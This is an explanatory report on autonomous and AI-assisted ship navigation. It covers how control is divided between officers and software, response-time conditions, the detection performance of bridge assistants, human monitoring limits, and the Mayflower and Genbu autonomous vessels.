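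The machinery row shows why it is easier to remove the crew from the bridge than from the whole ship. Software can switch to a spare generator, but it cannot replace a worn pump. *Analyzing the Feasibility of an Unmanned Cargo Ship for Different Operational Phases* lists the frequent maintenance of power and propulsion systems among the biggest obstacles to running a large cargo ship without a crew. Torsten Pedersen, who runs ship management for the container line CMA CGM's own fleet, expects to see no unmanned ships in his lifetime except in trials. He argues in The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* that nobody will want a ship stuck in the Pacific with no one aboard.

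Other ships would have different entries. Rødseth and colleagues expect an uncrewed ship to combine automatic berthing control with remote control from shore, so berthing need not stay with a master on the bridge. Emergency response would be harder to automate on a ferry than on a cargo ship, because designers cannot define in advance how passengers will behave in an evacuation.

The grid doesn't show whether the controls can be left unattended. An officer who only makes the final decision has to be at the controls as much as one who does everything. Rødseth makes this criticism of the four-stage "pipeline" in his 2018 paper, and adds that the pipeline may distance people from the physical situation. As software takes over the earlier stages, the person who remains may not understand a sudden change well enough to respond to it.

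Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, accept the broader criticism that models based on how people process information may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so the models' predictions can be wrong. The grid is useful for listing who does what, but it cannot predict how well the tasks will be done.

### The operational envelope

Each entry in the grid is valid only in certain conditions. Software that avoids ships in clear weather may be unable to do so in fog or after a radar fails. In *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021) use "operational envelope" to mean all the conditions and scenarios a ship system is designed to handle, including the fairway, weather, traffic and the state of the ship's own equipment.

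In *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2020) adapt the operational envelope from the car industry's "operational design domain", the conditions in which a driving system works, and add the division of responsibility between people and automation. A strait can therefore lie inside a ship's envelope even if its software cannot navigate there, as long as an officer can. Fjørtoft and Rødseth treat the envelope as the basis for assigning tasks, designing the controls that people use, and testing the automation.

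Rødseth and colleagues work through an example voyage between Orkanger and Trondheim in Norway. The outward and return trips each consist of ten legs and port operations. Many of these twenty are alike, so the researchers group them into six kinds of situation. They use eight separate assignments to divide three functions (energy production, cargo handling and navigation) between people and automation. One assignment covers energy production for the whole trip. Navigation needs several, and an operator controls it in port and in dense traffic.

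For any one function, assignments must not overlap, and together they must cover every state in the envelope, so that exactly one assignment always determines who should be in control. If two assignments overlapped, the officer and the software could each believe that the other was steering, while a gap between assignments would leave nobody steering.

The envelope also makes it easier to move a ship to new waters. If every situation on the new route falls within one the designers have already covered, the old assignments still apply. This depends on the first list being complete, and the researchers say that how to ensure completeness is still being studied.

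### Constrained autonomy

The Norwegian researchers prefer to share control through the "constrained autonomy" described earlier, in which the software calls a person when it reaches a set limit. Rødseth's 2018 paper adds that the designers must set the limits so that the call comes before the person has to act.

He contrasts this with "partial autonomy", in which the software may be just as capable, but the operator doesn't know its limits and the software can't detect them. The operator has to judge how long it is safe to be away and may have to step in at short notice. Rødseth concludes that partial autonomy will not generally allow a smaller crew than ordinary automation does. So even with better software, officers can leave the bridge only if they can rely on being warned when they need to take over.

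Some limits are fairly easy to express. For a lookout system, they could be the weather in which it reliably identifies objects of a given size and type. For collision avoidance, they could be the number of ships nearby, their distance and the width of the channel.

There are several arguments for imposing such limits:

- AI performs well only in situations that it has trained on or that its programmers have provided for, as Murray, Rødseth and colleagues, in *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships*, point out.
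- Limits reduce the number of situations that engineers have to test. Rare combinations of ships and weather are hard to test for, and a limit can leave them to a person. This matters most for deep learning, the method behind much image recognition, because nobody can define in advance what such a system is capable of.
- Software can predict what the person steering another ship will probably do, but it cannot know. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl think the risk of acting on such a prediction may be too high, so a human operator will often be necessary in complex encounters.

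This division of control depends on the software recognising when it has reached a limit, which it may fail to do. Counting the ships on a radar screen is easy, but a camera that misses an unlit boat will not trigger an alarm about it. Rødseth conceded in 2018 that it was not yet clear how easily designers could identify and implement the limits.

Under constrained autonomy, the rarest problems also go to someone who was doing something else a few minutes earlier. Rødseth thought early warnings should reduce the resulting confusion, but he and his team had not studied whether they did.

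Even so, the idea has remained central to the group's work. *Levels of autonomy for ships* (Rødseth et al., 2022) concluded that "constrained autonomy" was a more relevant term for ships at the time than "full autonomy".

### The response-time condition

Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl express "in time" with two quantities:

- **T_MR, the maximum response time,** is the longest that an operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act.
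- **T_DL, the response deadline,** is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship or process safe by itself in the same situation.

The operator can safely be away from the controls only if

**T_DL > T_MR.**

The condition is cautious because it compares the automation's shortest time with the person's longest. An officer who usually reaches the bridge in two minutes but sometimes takes eight has a T_MR of at least eight minutes.

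The researchers suggest rough values for T_MR of 20 minutes for a crew who are asleep and one minute for someone who is awake but busy with another task. Rødseth and Wennersberg think that an operator in a remote operations centre would very likely need less than a minute, assuming that each operator looks after no more than six ships and can pass complex incidents to colleagues. This estimate is their judgement and is not based on measurements from ships. They also cite experiments with car drivers, for whom seven seconds may be enough, but warn that people come to understand a situation differently on a ship or in a shore centre.

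The design of the control room also affects T_MR. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes shore screens that normally show only the most critical information about each ship and switch to a fuller view when a ship has a problem. Even an operator who is already at the screens needs time to take in the fuller view, and that time is part of T_MR.

Rødseth and Wennersberg also use T_DL to distinguish four modes of operation. If T_DL is zero, a person has to be at the controls all the time. If it is above zero but the system cannot calculate it, the person can step away briefly but has to judge for how long. If the system can calculate it and it exceeds T_MR, the person can do something else until the alarm sounds. If it is infinite, the ship does not need a person to control it.

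### A worked example

Suppose a ship's software can detect and track other vessels but has to call an officer to avoid them. T_DL is then the distance left before the officer must act, divided by the speed at which the vessels are approaching each other. The numbers below are illustrative, not recommended safety margins.

A large ship appears 6 nautical miles away, and the officer must begin to avoid it by the time it is 2 miles away. The ships are closing at 24 knots (0.4 miles a minute), as they would if they met head-on at 12 knots each. T_DL is the time they take to close from 6 miles to 2, which is 10 minutes.

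A small boat is harder to detect and appears only at 2 miles. The officer must begin to avoid it by the time it is 0.5 miles away, which leaves 3.75 minutes at the same closing speed.

An officer who needs 5 minutes to respond can be off the bridge in the first case but not in the second. A shore operator who needs one minute could handle both. Reducing the ship's speed by 8 knots would lower the closing speed with the boat to 16 knots and give the officer about 5.6 minutes, which is just enough.

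Reversing the same calculation gives the detection range the sensors need. The table shows the distance this range must exceed at a closing speed of 24 knots.

| Time the person needs | Large ship, to avoid by 2 miles | Small boat, to avoid by 0.5 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.4 miles | 0.9 miles |
| 5 minutes | 4 miles | 2.5 miles |
| 20 minutes | 10 miles | 8.5 miles |

The bottom row is for a sleeping crew with no one ashore as backup. Rødseth and Wennersberg think a 20-minute warning may be feasible in open sea and fair weather with good long-range radar. Detecting the large ship in this example at 10 miles seems plausible, but detecting a small boat at 8.5 miles would be much harder, especially if it were made of wood or fibreglass, which reflect radar poorly.

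The officer has to decide whether to leave the bridge before knowing which kind of vessel will turn up. If small boats might be about, one could appear at 2 miles at any moment, and the officer would then have 3.75 minutes. Under Rødseth's 2018 version of the condition, every situation that could follow from the present one and would need an operator must explicitly stay safe for longer than the operator is allowed to take. The officer in the example can therefore leave the bridge only where small boats are very unlikely or the software can avoid them without help.

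Navigation may not be what sets the deadline. Each function has its own T_DL, and the shortest one applies to the whole ship:

**T_DL (ship) = the smallest T_DL of any function.**

Suppose a ship has 10 minutes to avoid the nearest vessel, but its overheating engine will shut down in 3. The deadline is then 3 minutes, and an officer who needs 5 minutes to respond would be too late. Improving only the collision-avoidance software would not help in this case.

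### When nobody answers the call

Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl also set out how software should hand over control. In their example, the system navigates until the traffic becomes too dense, then sends the operator a "request to intervene" and keeps control while it waits. If the operator does not take over by the deadline, or the situation worsens too far, the system puts the ship into a fallback state, for example by stopping and holding position until the operator takes control.

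An ordinary handover at the entrance to a strait is a planned change inside the operational envelope, since the software was never supposed to navigate the strait. A fallback, by contrast, begins when the ship can no longer stay within the envelope, for instance because a critical system has failed or nobody has answered.

Holding position is not always safe, because a stopped ship can still drift or lie in another vessel's path, so the researchers at first used the term "minimum risk condition" instead of calling the condition safe. Rødseth and Wennersberg later preferred "fallback state", a term from the international vocabulary, because the risk has to be tolerable but need not be the lowest possible.

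Rødseth's 2018 paper also describes a two-level arrangement from DNV GL. At the first level, some of the ship's systems keep working and the ship may be able to recover. At the second, the last resort, the ship takes a very basic step, such as dropping anchor or shutting down its engine, and probably needs human help before it can continue.

### An empty bridge in open ocean

Several projects have tried to apply these ideas to crewed ships. Lehtovaara and Tervo, in *B0*, proposed a "conditionally and periodically unmanned bridge", on which the crew could hand control of the ship to the machine in certain conditions. They distinguished between what a vessel can technically do and how it is operating at a given moment. A related project, BZERO, aimed to leave the bridge without a watch for eight hours, according to *Learning to Swim*.

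On 16 June 2026, the American classification society ABS (2026) announced the newest attempt, a joint study with Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and Avikus, a Korean company that makes autonomous navigation systems. They plan to develop a "conditional unmanned bridge" for one of Polaris's very large ore carriers, which can carry 325,000 deadweight tonnes. Polaris considers this type of ship suitable because it spends so much time in open ocean.

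The bridge would be empty only in defined low-risk conditions, such as an ocean passage. The partners intend to take crew response times into account, so they evidently expect people to remain on the ship and come when called. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* refers to "fully unmanned operations" in light traffic, but this seems to describe the bridge rather than the whole ship.

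The partners have not yet said where the boundary between human and automated control will lie. Polaris will examine how its ships of this size operate and derive numerical limits from real crew data, including response times. Avikus will define how the navigation system should work and what it must be able to do. In the Norwegian researchers' terms, Polaris will supply the evidence for T_MR, while Avikus's requirements will largely determine T_DL. The shipbuilder will identify changes to the ship's design, and ABS will review the concept's safety and identify where it falls short of current regulations and standards. The partners will then refine the concept to address those gaps.

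Measured response times would improve on rough figures such as one minute and 20 minutes. But an officer already on the bridge can respond to an alarm much faster than one in a cabin or at dinner, so Polaris could set T_MR too low if it relies mainly on records from ordinary watches. The partners would need to time people coming from the places where they would actually be, including at night.

The partners also expect the unmanned bridge to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the IMO's new code. They may be right, since the software would have less to do than if it ran a whole voyage, but Avikus and the shipbuilder have products to sell. The announcement covers a concept study, not a sea trial, and gives no traffic limit or minimum warning time. ABS says the partners will compile the outcomes in a technical publication, but as of early October 2026 they do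 not appear to have released any results.

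## Evidence from ships where the crew decides and AI advises

AI assistants already help officers keep watch on many merchant ships, though the unmanned bridge is still a concept study. Results from 2026 give some idea of how well one of these assistants detects other vessels and whether ships that carry it have fewer close encounters. It is less clear how alert officers remain when they use it.

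### How a bridge assistant works

A bridge assistant combines several sensors because each misses something. AIS shows only ships that are transmitting. Radar also detects ships that aren't, though it can miss a small wooden boat. A camera may detect that boat by day, and a thermal camera may at night.

Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation* describes Orca AI's SeaPod, a unit on top of the bridge with day and thermal cameras that cover up to 360 degrees. Its software identifies and classifies objects, estimates how far away they are and shows them on the bridge console. HiNAS, the Korean system aboard the Prism Courage, combines camera images with radar and AIS data, according to *Maritime autonomous pioneer* by its maker, Avikus.

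To judge whether another ship is a danger, an assistant calculates the closest point of approach (CPA). This is the smallest distance that will separate the two ships if both hold their course and speed. The time left until then is the TCPA. If r is the other ship's position relative to one's own ship and v is its relative velocity, then

**TCPA = −(r · v) ÷ |v|²** and **CPA = |r + v × TCPA|.**

If ship B in the earlier crossing starts half a mile further from the point where its track meets ship A's, it is 6.5 nautical miles east and 6 miles north of A. Relative to A, it moves west at 12 knots and south at 12 knots. The product r · v is then −150 and |v|² is 288, so the TCPA is 150 ÷ 288 of an hour, or 31 minutes. B will then be a quarter of a mile east and a quarter of a mile south of A, so the CPA is about 0.35 miles.

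The officer's settings determine whether a closest approach of 0.35 miles sets off a warning. In *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*, Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022) studied Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), an assistant from the Finnish company Wärtsilä. They set its limits at 0.5 miles and 24 minutes. With those settings, AIM would not flag B for the first seven minutes, because the closest approach is still more than 24 minutes away. It would then mark B in red and suggest a change of course or speed within a couple of minutes.

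AIM suggests an earlier, smaller turn when the time limit is longer, and a bigger turn when the distance limit is larger. If it cannot find a manoeuvre that keeps the chosen distance, it tries a smaller distance and notifies the officer. The settings are in effect the officer's interpretation of the COLREGs, which require action "in ample time" without giving a number. The researchers chose settings close to ordinary practice. An analysis of Norwegian waters that they cite found that ships acted on average 18 to 20 minutes before the closest approach and passed about 0.6 miles apart, though individual ships varied widely.

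AIM assumes that every other ship will hold its course and speed, so a suggestion can become useless as soon as one of them turns. A "play ahead" function shows the officer where the ships would end up under that assumption. If the officer ignores a suggestion, AIM keeps calculating new ones, which may differ considerably from the first.

Once the officer accepts a new course, a track-following autopilot makes the turn, but the officer normally changes speed by hand. AIM is therefore at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale for course and level 4 for speed, and a ship that uses it is AI-lite on both tests. The difference from a full AI captain can still be very small. According to Weber and colleagues, AIM's default suggestion is the manoeuvre it would carry out if the ship were autonomous.

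### How well one system detects other vessels

Lloyd's Register tested Orca AI's system on a feeder container ship that sailed from Gioia Tauro in Italy to Malta by way of Bar in Montenegro. The route included the crowded Strait of Messina, the anchorage at Marsaxlokk and open water. With an assessor on board, Lloyd's Register compared the system with what Computer Weekly calls "established navigation references".

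Reiner (2026), in *AI at Sea*, gives the results. Over 828 nautical miles and 739 targets, the system achieved 94% precision and 98.6% recall, with no downtime. The two measures describe different kinds of error:

- **Precision** is the share of the system's detections that correspond to real objects. The other 6% were false.
- **Recall** is the share of the real objects that the system detected. It missed the other 1.4%.

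To turn these percentages into numbers of errors, one needs to know what the 739 counts. It could be the real objects that the ship met or the detections that the system made, and Reiner does not specify which. Fortunately, it makes little difference:

| If the 739 targets are | Real objects | Correct detections | Missed objects | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 739 | 729 | 10 | 47 |
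| Detections by the system | 705 | 695 | 10 | 44 |

The system therefore missed about ten objects, or about one every 80 miles, and reported about 45 that were not there, or about one every 18 miles. A false detection may not have set off an alarm, since the system could have placed the object well clear of the ship.

This is a good result for a tool that backs up an officer, but it would be harder to accept if the tool replaced the officer, because ten missed objects in a single short voyage could include one on a collision course. The result also comes from one ship on one route. If the detections were independent of each other, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.5% because of chance alone.

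The overall recall may also hide poor performance on small craft and craft with a weak radar signature, which officers most need help detecting. Reiner reports that the targets included such craft but gives no separate figure for them. If there were 50 of them and they accounted for all ten misses, the system would have found only 80% of them. The count of misses also leaves out any boat that the cameras, the reference instruments and the assessor all overlooked.

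Recall also does not measure how far away an object was when the system detected it. A boat detected at three miles and one detected at 300 metres both count as successes, but only the first leaves time to act. An owner would need to know the detection range before letting an officer leave the bridge, because it largely determines the response deadline described in the previous section.

Lloyd's Register also collected feedback from the crew, which its human factors lead, Stephanie McLay, considered as important as the technology. She seems right, because accurate detection is useful only if it changes what the officer does.

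### Whether ships have fewer close encounters

A larger study covered 139 ships in service fitted with Orca AI's system and more than 10.8 million nautical miles, or about 78,000 per ship. Reiner reports that high-severity close encounters fell by 52% between "the early adaptation period" and months 10 to 12.

Close encounters are a sensible thing to count because collisions are so rare that 139 ships would probably have too few in a year to show any effect. But the ships already had the system during the adaptation period, so the study compares early use with later use. It does not measure how a ship with the system compares with the same ship without it, which is what a shipowner would most like to know.

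The real improvement depends on the encounter rate before installation, as some invented figures show. Suppose ships had 14 high-severity encounters per 100,000 miles during the adaptation period and 6.7 in months 10 to 12, a fall of 52%. If they had 10 before installation, the real improvement was 33%. If they had 7, it was only about 4%, and most of the fall came from officers getting over the disruption of a new screen. But if the system made the ships safer from its first day, 52% understates the benefit.

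A control group would help separate these possibilities, but Reiner mentions none. Without one, several other changes could account for part of the fall. Ships may have moved to quieter routes, or a company may have replaced some of its captains. Managers may have started coaching their crews, which the system makes easier. It would also help to know how the study defined "high-severity" and whether the definition stayed the same throughout.

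Reiner attributes the study to Orca AI alone, the company that sells the system. The ship insurer NorthStandard also took part, but its role is unclear. Because insurers pay for collisions, NorthStandard has a reason to want an accurate answer. The result deserves more weight if NorthStandard analysed the data independently than if it only supplied ships or publicity.

The study makes it plausible that ships improve during their first year with the system, but it is weak evidence that the system halves the risk. A better test would be fairly easy to run, because the cameras could record encounters for three months with the bridge screen switched off. Those months would give a true baseline for the following year, and switching the screens on at different times on different ships would provide a control group.

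### The Prism Courage

Unlike the systems described so far, which leave the decision to the officer, HiNAS 2.0 chose routes and speeds, recognised nearby ships and controlled the steering in real time on the Prism Courage, a large liquefied natural gas carrier. The ship left Freeport, Texas, on 1 May 2022, passed through the Panama Canal and reached Boryeong in South Korea after 33 days, according to MarineLink's *LNG Carrier Sails from US to South Korea Using Autonomous Navigation* (2022).

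It did this for about half of a roughly 20,000-kilometre voyage. Engadget's *Hyundai says it's the first to pilot a large autonomous ship* reports that people navigated the other half and that most of the route was in open sea. The test left out much of what makes navigation difficult, such as docking and crowded harbours.

As discussed earlier, the two tests gave different results for this ship because the software made the decisions while a crew stood by to catch mistakes. This was true only for the half of the voyage that HiNAS steered. For the other half, the ship was AI-lite on both tests.

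Avikus claims that the system recognised nearby ships to avoid collision about 100 times. This figure would be more informative with a count of how often the crew overruled the system or would have acted sooner. Conditions were also unusually good for supervision. Two classification societies, ABS and the Korean Register, monitored the voyage in real time, and a crew taking part in a world first is likely to pay closer attention than an officer on an ordinary night watch.

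The company also reported a fuel saving of around 7% on the crossing. It now reports on its website an average of 4.2% over 188,706 nautical miles of pilot use, which is probably a better guide to what a customer would save. Neither figure measures safety, but fuel savings are one reason owners buy the system.

Avikus now sells a version called HiNAS Control, which sets both heading and engine speed. In a January announcement, Avikus (2026) states that the system "navigates without crew intervention". On its website, the company requires a certified officer to keep a safe navigational watch at all times and notes that the captain can take manual control instantly. These statements can both be true, since the officer has to watch but need not touch the controls. Avikus calls this arrangement "Level 2", which is unrelated to the IMO's degree two, a remotely controlled ship with seafarers aboard.

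If the weather becomes too severe for the sensors, HiNAS alerts the crew and returns control to them. An officer who may have spent hours only watching must then start navigating in conditions that the software could not handle.

### How many ships use these systems

Orca AI's co-founder, Dor Raviv, told Computer Weekly that more than 1,200 vessels use the company's system. The shipowner Seaspan, one of its larger customers, expanded from a limited trial to 100 ships.

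Systems that steer are less common. The January contract was for 40 ships belonging to HMM, South Korea's largest carrier, and Avikus said the deal brought the total it had supplied as retrofits to large commercial vessels to more than 100 units. In July, Avikus (2026) announced that another Korean line, KMTC, would have 14 ships with HiNAS Control. BriefGlance's *HD Hyundai's Avikus Secures First Universal Autonomous Navigation Certification* puts total orders at more than 500 by April 2026. Many of those may be for ships still under construction, so the number in service is probably much lower.

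The makers supplied all these numbers, which are small compared with a world fleet of tens of thousands of merchant ships. Still, they show that both kinds of system have moved beyond trials. They also mean that hundreds of officers may soon be supervising software that steers, so it is important to know whether people can do this.

### Whether people can keep watch over a machine

In its annual report for 2024, the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch wrote that "humans do not make good monitors" and that people with too little to do will find something else to occupy them (MAIB, 2025). It called for a radical rethink of the watchkeeper's role. IIMS, a marine surveyors' institute, reproduces the passage in *UK MAIB Annual Report 2024 published*.

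This objection applies more strongly to systems that steer than to systems that warn. When HiNAS steers, the officer monitors the software, which is the job MAIB thinks people do badly. Orca AI's warning system monitors the sea alongside the officer and may detect what a bored person has missed, so MAIB's remark could even be an argument for buying such a system.

But the same passage also cites an earlier study by MAIB and its Danish counterpart, which found that officers can be reluctant to use electronic chart functions that would alert them to danger. This finding does count against assistants, because an assistant's warnings are of little use to an officer who has silenced them.

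MAIB based its call on a series of collisions, including the Solong's collision with the anchored tanker Stena Immaculate in March 2025. An interim report suggested neither ship had a dedicated lookout, according to the BBC's *'Radical rethink needed' over ship lookouts after North Sea crash*. An electronic lookout might well have helped there.

Another case on the list fits the argument less well. In October 2023 the cargo ship Verity and the bulk carrier Polesie collided in the German part of the North Sea, and five of Verity's crew died. MAIB's final report came out in February 2026, after the call for a rethink. The Maritime Executive's *UK Report on Fatal 2023 Collision* (2026) quotes MAIB's finding that both watchkeepers "were willing to accept inappropriately close passing distances" although they had room to manoeuvre. They acted late, and not clearly enough for others to notice.

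That seems to be a failure of judgement more than of attention, though MAIB could not fully establish the reasoning on Polesie's bridge. An assistant might have recommended an earlier turn. But an officer who is content to pass very close can also set a small limit for the closest point of approach (CPA), which would delay the warning or prevent it.

### What the experiments show

In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues in Berlin tested whether automation makes people less aware of their surroundings. Sixteen students each took a simulated 75-metre coaster along two routes through a Danish fjord, steering one by hand and letting an autopilot follow the other. Three times on each route, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the screen and asked what was nearby, what it meant for the ship and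 what would happen next.

The students knew less about their situation when the autopilot was steering. The difference was statistically clear (p = 0.0008) but not very large, and it was greatest for questions about what would happen next. The students were also worse at saying how many vessels were close by but, if anything, better at describing buildings on the shore. They were evidently still looking out of the window, but paying less attention to the things that mattered for navigation.

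The researchers had also given half of the students extra tasks, such as cancelling alarms and remembering numbers. These tasks lowered awareness too, and the autopilot did not offset the loss. This counts against the common argument that automation frees a busy officer to concentrate on the traffic.

This result calls for caution. None of the students had a boating licence, although in earlier work the researchers had found no systematic differences between students and professionals. The questions about the future covered how far away the next waypoint was and how the ship would turn there. Someone who is not steering has less need to know either, but may still have a good idea of where other ships are going. The autopilot was also simple and did not avoid traffic.

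In a study by Weber and colleagues, nineteen Swedish navigators, including final-year students, each took part in exercises with three ships, with and without AIM. They regarded AIM as an adviser and valued it mainly for showing how a traffic situation could develop, which most navigators find difficult to picture. Looking ahead was also the skill that suffered most under the autopilot in Berlin. This suggests that leaving the choice to the officer may support a skill that lapses when a tool does the steering. The Swedish finding is based on the navigators' opinions, however, not on a measured gain in awareness.

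AI-generated explanations might help a supervising officer. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) reports an early test in which experienced mariners monitored a simulated collision-avoidance system that explained why it chose one manoeuvre over another. Only four people took part, and the simulation gave the system the exact position of every other vessel. The researchers describe the study as exploratory. Four participants can help find faults in a display, but they are too few to measure how often officers miss a bad decision.

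None of this work reproduces the situation that worries MAIB most. The Swedish exercises lasted 20 to 25 minutes, and the students in Berlin sailed each route for about as long. A watch at sea commonly lasts four hours, much of it with nothing in sight. Attention probably declines further in that time, but these experiments were too short to show it.

### Alarms and the loss of skill

Engine crews have dealt with this problem for longer, because many engine rooms have run without a continuous watch for decades. Paul Morgan, a former marine engineer, describes the consequences in *Smarter Ships* (2026). Engineers used to learn the sound, smell and vibration of healthy machinery on watch. Now they respond to alarms, sometimes dozens in one watch, many of them trivial or repeated. They start to filter the alarms out and may miss an important one.

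He also thinks that younger engineers may manage the systems well but lack confidence when the systems fail. His article is an opinion piece without measurements, and an engine room differs from a bridge, where the officer can at least look outside. But the mechanism he describes is a practical reason to care about precision, because users may learn to ignore an assistant that reports a nonexistent vessel every hour or so.

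Nautilus Federation's *Maritime malaise*, a union article on boredom at sea, reports that most airline pilots find it helps to chat with the colleague beside them. One pilot treats the autopilot "like a bad co-pilot" and checks everything it does. An officer alone on the bridge at night has nobody to chat with but can still check the automation this way.

### The reply from operators and makers

People who run and sell these systems say that good crews get better with them. Torsten Pedersen, who led the introduction of Orca AI's system at Seaspan before moving to CMA CGM, told The Maritime Executive that the technology gives able and motivated people the best chance "to be as good as they can be". He thinks owners whose crews are merely happy to be on board will get no benefit.

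At Seaspan, he says, his team used the system's data to study how ships manoeuvred on arrival and departure, gave captains feedback and recognised the best of them. Safety improved immediately. Some risky patterns came from local pilots, and the company could use the data to discuss these with them. The benefit seems to have come less from alarms on the bridge than from managers ashore reviewing voyages afterwards, which doesn't depend on an officer staying alert to a screen.

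Orca AI's chief executive, Yarden Gross, says that there will always be a human in the loop and that the software only takes over tedious, repetitive tasks. This is reassuring about jobs, but it does not address MAIB's concern, because tedious tasks also keep an officer occupied, and without them the officer may have even less to do.

Kalevi Tervo of the engineering company ABB suggests a better approach, using the software where people are weakest. In MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026), he says the "sweet spot" for an electronic lookout is good weather on the open sea, where little changes and people become bored or tired. In busier waters, a human lookout does more than report what is there. Douglas Owen, a human factors consultant who worked on the same project, notes that a lookout who knows the passage plan may step in when something distracts the officer. He thinks software would have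 to be very sophisticated to do the same.

Makers also try to win officers' trust. Robosys Automation, which sells navigation software, ran simulator trials in Australia in which people tried to tell the software's courses from those set by human navigators. The company reports that the software's choices fell in the middle of the range, while the humans' were more extreme. Such trust will help sell the software, but it could worsen over-reliance if officers trust the software more than its error rate warrants.

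If Pedersen is right that the tools work only for motivated crews, they do least for the tired or careless watchkeepers who are most likely to cause a collision. The account of Seaspan's experience also comes from one manager, who favours the system. The Orca AI study could test Pedersen's claim if it reported results for each ship, which would show whether the fall in close encounters came from the worst ships or from those that were already good.

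## Evidence from vessels where AI decides

A few vessels go further than the Prism Courage, either by sailing with nobody aboard or by carrying software for the whole voyage from berth to berth. The best documented are the Mayflower, which crossed the Atlantic uncrewed in 2022, and the Genbu, a Japanese container ship that entered service with autonomous navigation in January 2026. Much more public information is available about their equipment and certificates than about how well their software makes decisions.

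### Inside the Mayflower's AI Captain

The AI Captain is a set of separate programs, and only the image recognition program was clearly trained on examples. Andy Stanford-Clark, IBM's chief technology officer for the UK and Ireland, said in the engineering magazine Ingenia (*The Mayflower sails again*, March 2021) that the team had uploaded 2.5 million labelled pictures of everything from yachts to icebergs. Cameras on Plymouth Sound had photographed similar objects in different weather over two years. IBM puts the number of images used in training at over one million, so the team may not have used them all.

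| Part | What it does | Where its behaviour comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Identifies objects in the camera pictures | Learned from labelled images, then fixed for the voyage |
| Sensor fusion | Combines cameras, radar, AIS, depth, weather and charts into a hazard map | Apparently programmed |
| Ship-handling data | Predict how the ship will turn, speed up and slow down | Measured in trials, then programmed |
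| Rules engine | Applies the COLREGs | Written rules |
| Optimiser | Helps to compare possible actions | Mathematical modelling |
| Safety Manager | Backs up the AI Captain's decisions | Not described in detail |

The optimiser is IBM's CPLEX. Such programs find the option that minimises a quantity, such as time or fuel use, while satisfying constraints such as staying out of unsafe water. IBM credits CPLEX with "decision support" but does not specify which quantities it considered on the Mayflower. Nor does IBM explain what the Safety Manager does when its assessment conflicts with the AI Captain's, although this response is the software's main protection against an unsafe action.

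Written rules make a decision easy to inspect afterwards, but they cannot correct a mistake that the image recognition has already made. Suppose a boat engaged in fishing approaches from the Mayflower's port side, and the software classifies it as an ordinary motor vessel. The rules engine will treat the other boat as the one that must give way and will hold the Mayflower's course, although the Mayflower should keep clear of a boat that is fishing. The log would show that the rules were applied correctly, but to the wrong type of vessel.

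The AI Captain's reactions come largely from rules that people wrote, which is hard to reconcile with Stanford-Clark's statement to Ingenia that an autonomous system "has learned how to react in a completely unforeseen situation". Marine AI tested those reactions in thousands of hours of simulated sailing, using a digital twin, a computer model of the ship. Engineers could add a ship, an iceberg, a buoy or a seagull to the virtual camera pictures and see what the AI Captain did. Such tests can reveal bad decisions, but only in situations that somebody has thought to simulate.

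The team also prepared for computer failures. Scott told Cuomo that the programs run in self-contained packages, so a critical program such as the "COLREGs manager" can move from a failed computer to a working one. IBM counts 15 computing devices on board, and they process data without a connection to land.

### The Mayflower's two attempts

The Mayflower first set out from Plymouth, England, in June 2021. It turned back after about three days, when part of its generator's exhaust system broke. That September, Scott told Cuomo that another system had failed while the ship was in "recovery mode", and that the team had moved the critical software to systems that still worked.

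She left again in late April 2022 and had to stop in the Azores to repair an electrical problem with the equipment that starts her generator. After a further fault in that equipment, the team chose to head for Halifax, Nova Scotia, instead of Massachusetts. She reached Halifax on 5 June, after 40 days and about 3,500 miles, and continued to Plymouth, Massachusetts, later that month. A note at the end of Ingenia's article gives only the June 2021 departure and the June 2022 arrival, which makes the two attempts look like one year-long voyage.

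The original plan was to cross 3,100 miles in two weeks. The actual voyage averaged about 88 miles a day, or 3.6 miles an hour, including time in the Azores. IBM gives the ship's speed as over 10 knots, so at full speed it would have covered the same distance in less than two weeks.

The known faults were therefore in the machinery, the electrical system and the computers. The project attributed neither year's diversion to a bad navigating decision. People nevertheless did a good deal to get the ship across:

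- They ordered the return to Plymouth in 2021 and moved software between computers on the way.
- They chose the diversions to the Azores and Halifax in 2022, and technicians repaired the ship in port.
- They could send new image-recognition models and urgent software fixes to the ship at sea.
- They planned to escort her in and out of harbour with a crewed boat that had a short-range radio link to her controls.

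This evidence about the AI Captain is encouraging but limited. None of the accounts gives the number of vessels the Mayflower had to avoid, how close they came or how often a person changed the software's decision. As a statistical rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If the Mayflower handled a hypothetical 30 encounters without error, the AI Captain could still fail in as many as one encounter in ten. An ocean crossing also produces few encounters, because most of the route has little traffic.

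The first test of control is what happens when nobody intervenes, and by that test the Mayflower had a full AI captain in mid-ocean. The second test is who catches failures. On the Mayflower, that was other software and, when it could reach the ship, a team ashore. Ingenia reports that IBM assumed the ship might have no communications at any point in the crossing, and that any data that came back would be "a bonus".

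### What the Genbu's software controls

The Genbu is a much more ordinary ship than the Mayflower. She is 134.9 metres long, can carry 700 standard containers, and sails between Kobe and Tokyo by way of Osaka, Nagoya, Shimizu and Yokohama. According to the Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026), the classification society ClassNK certified her on 26 January 2026, Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) passed her two days later, and she entered regular service on 30 January.

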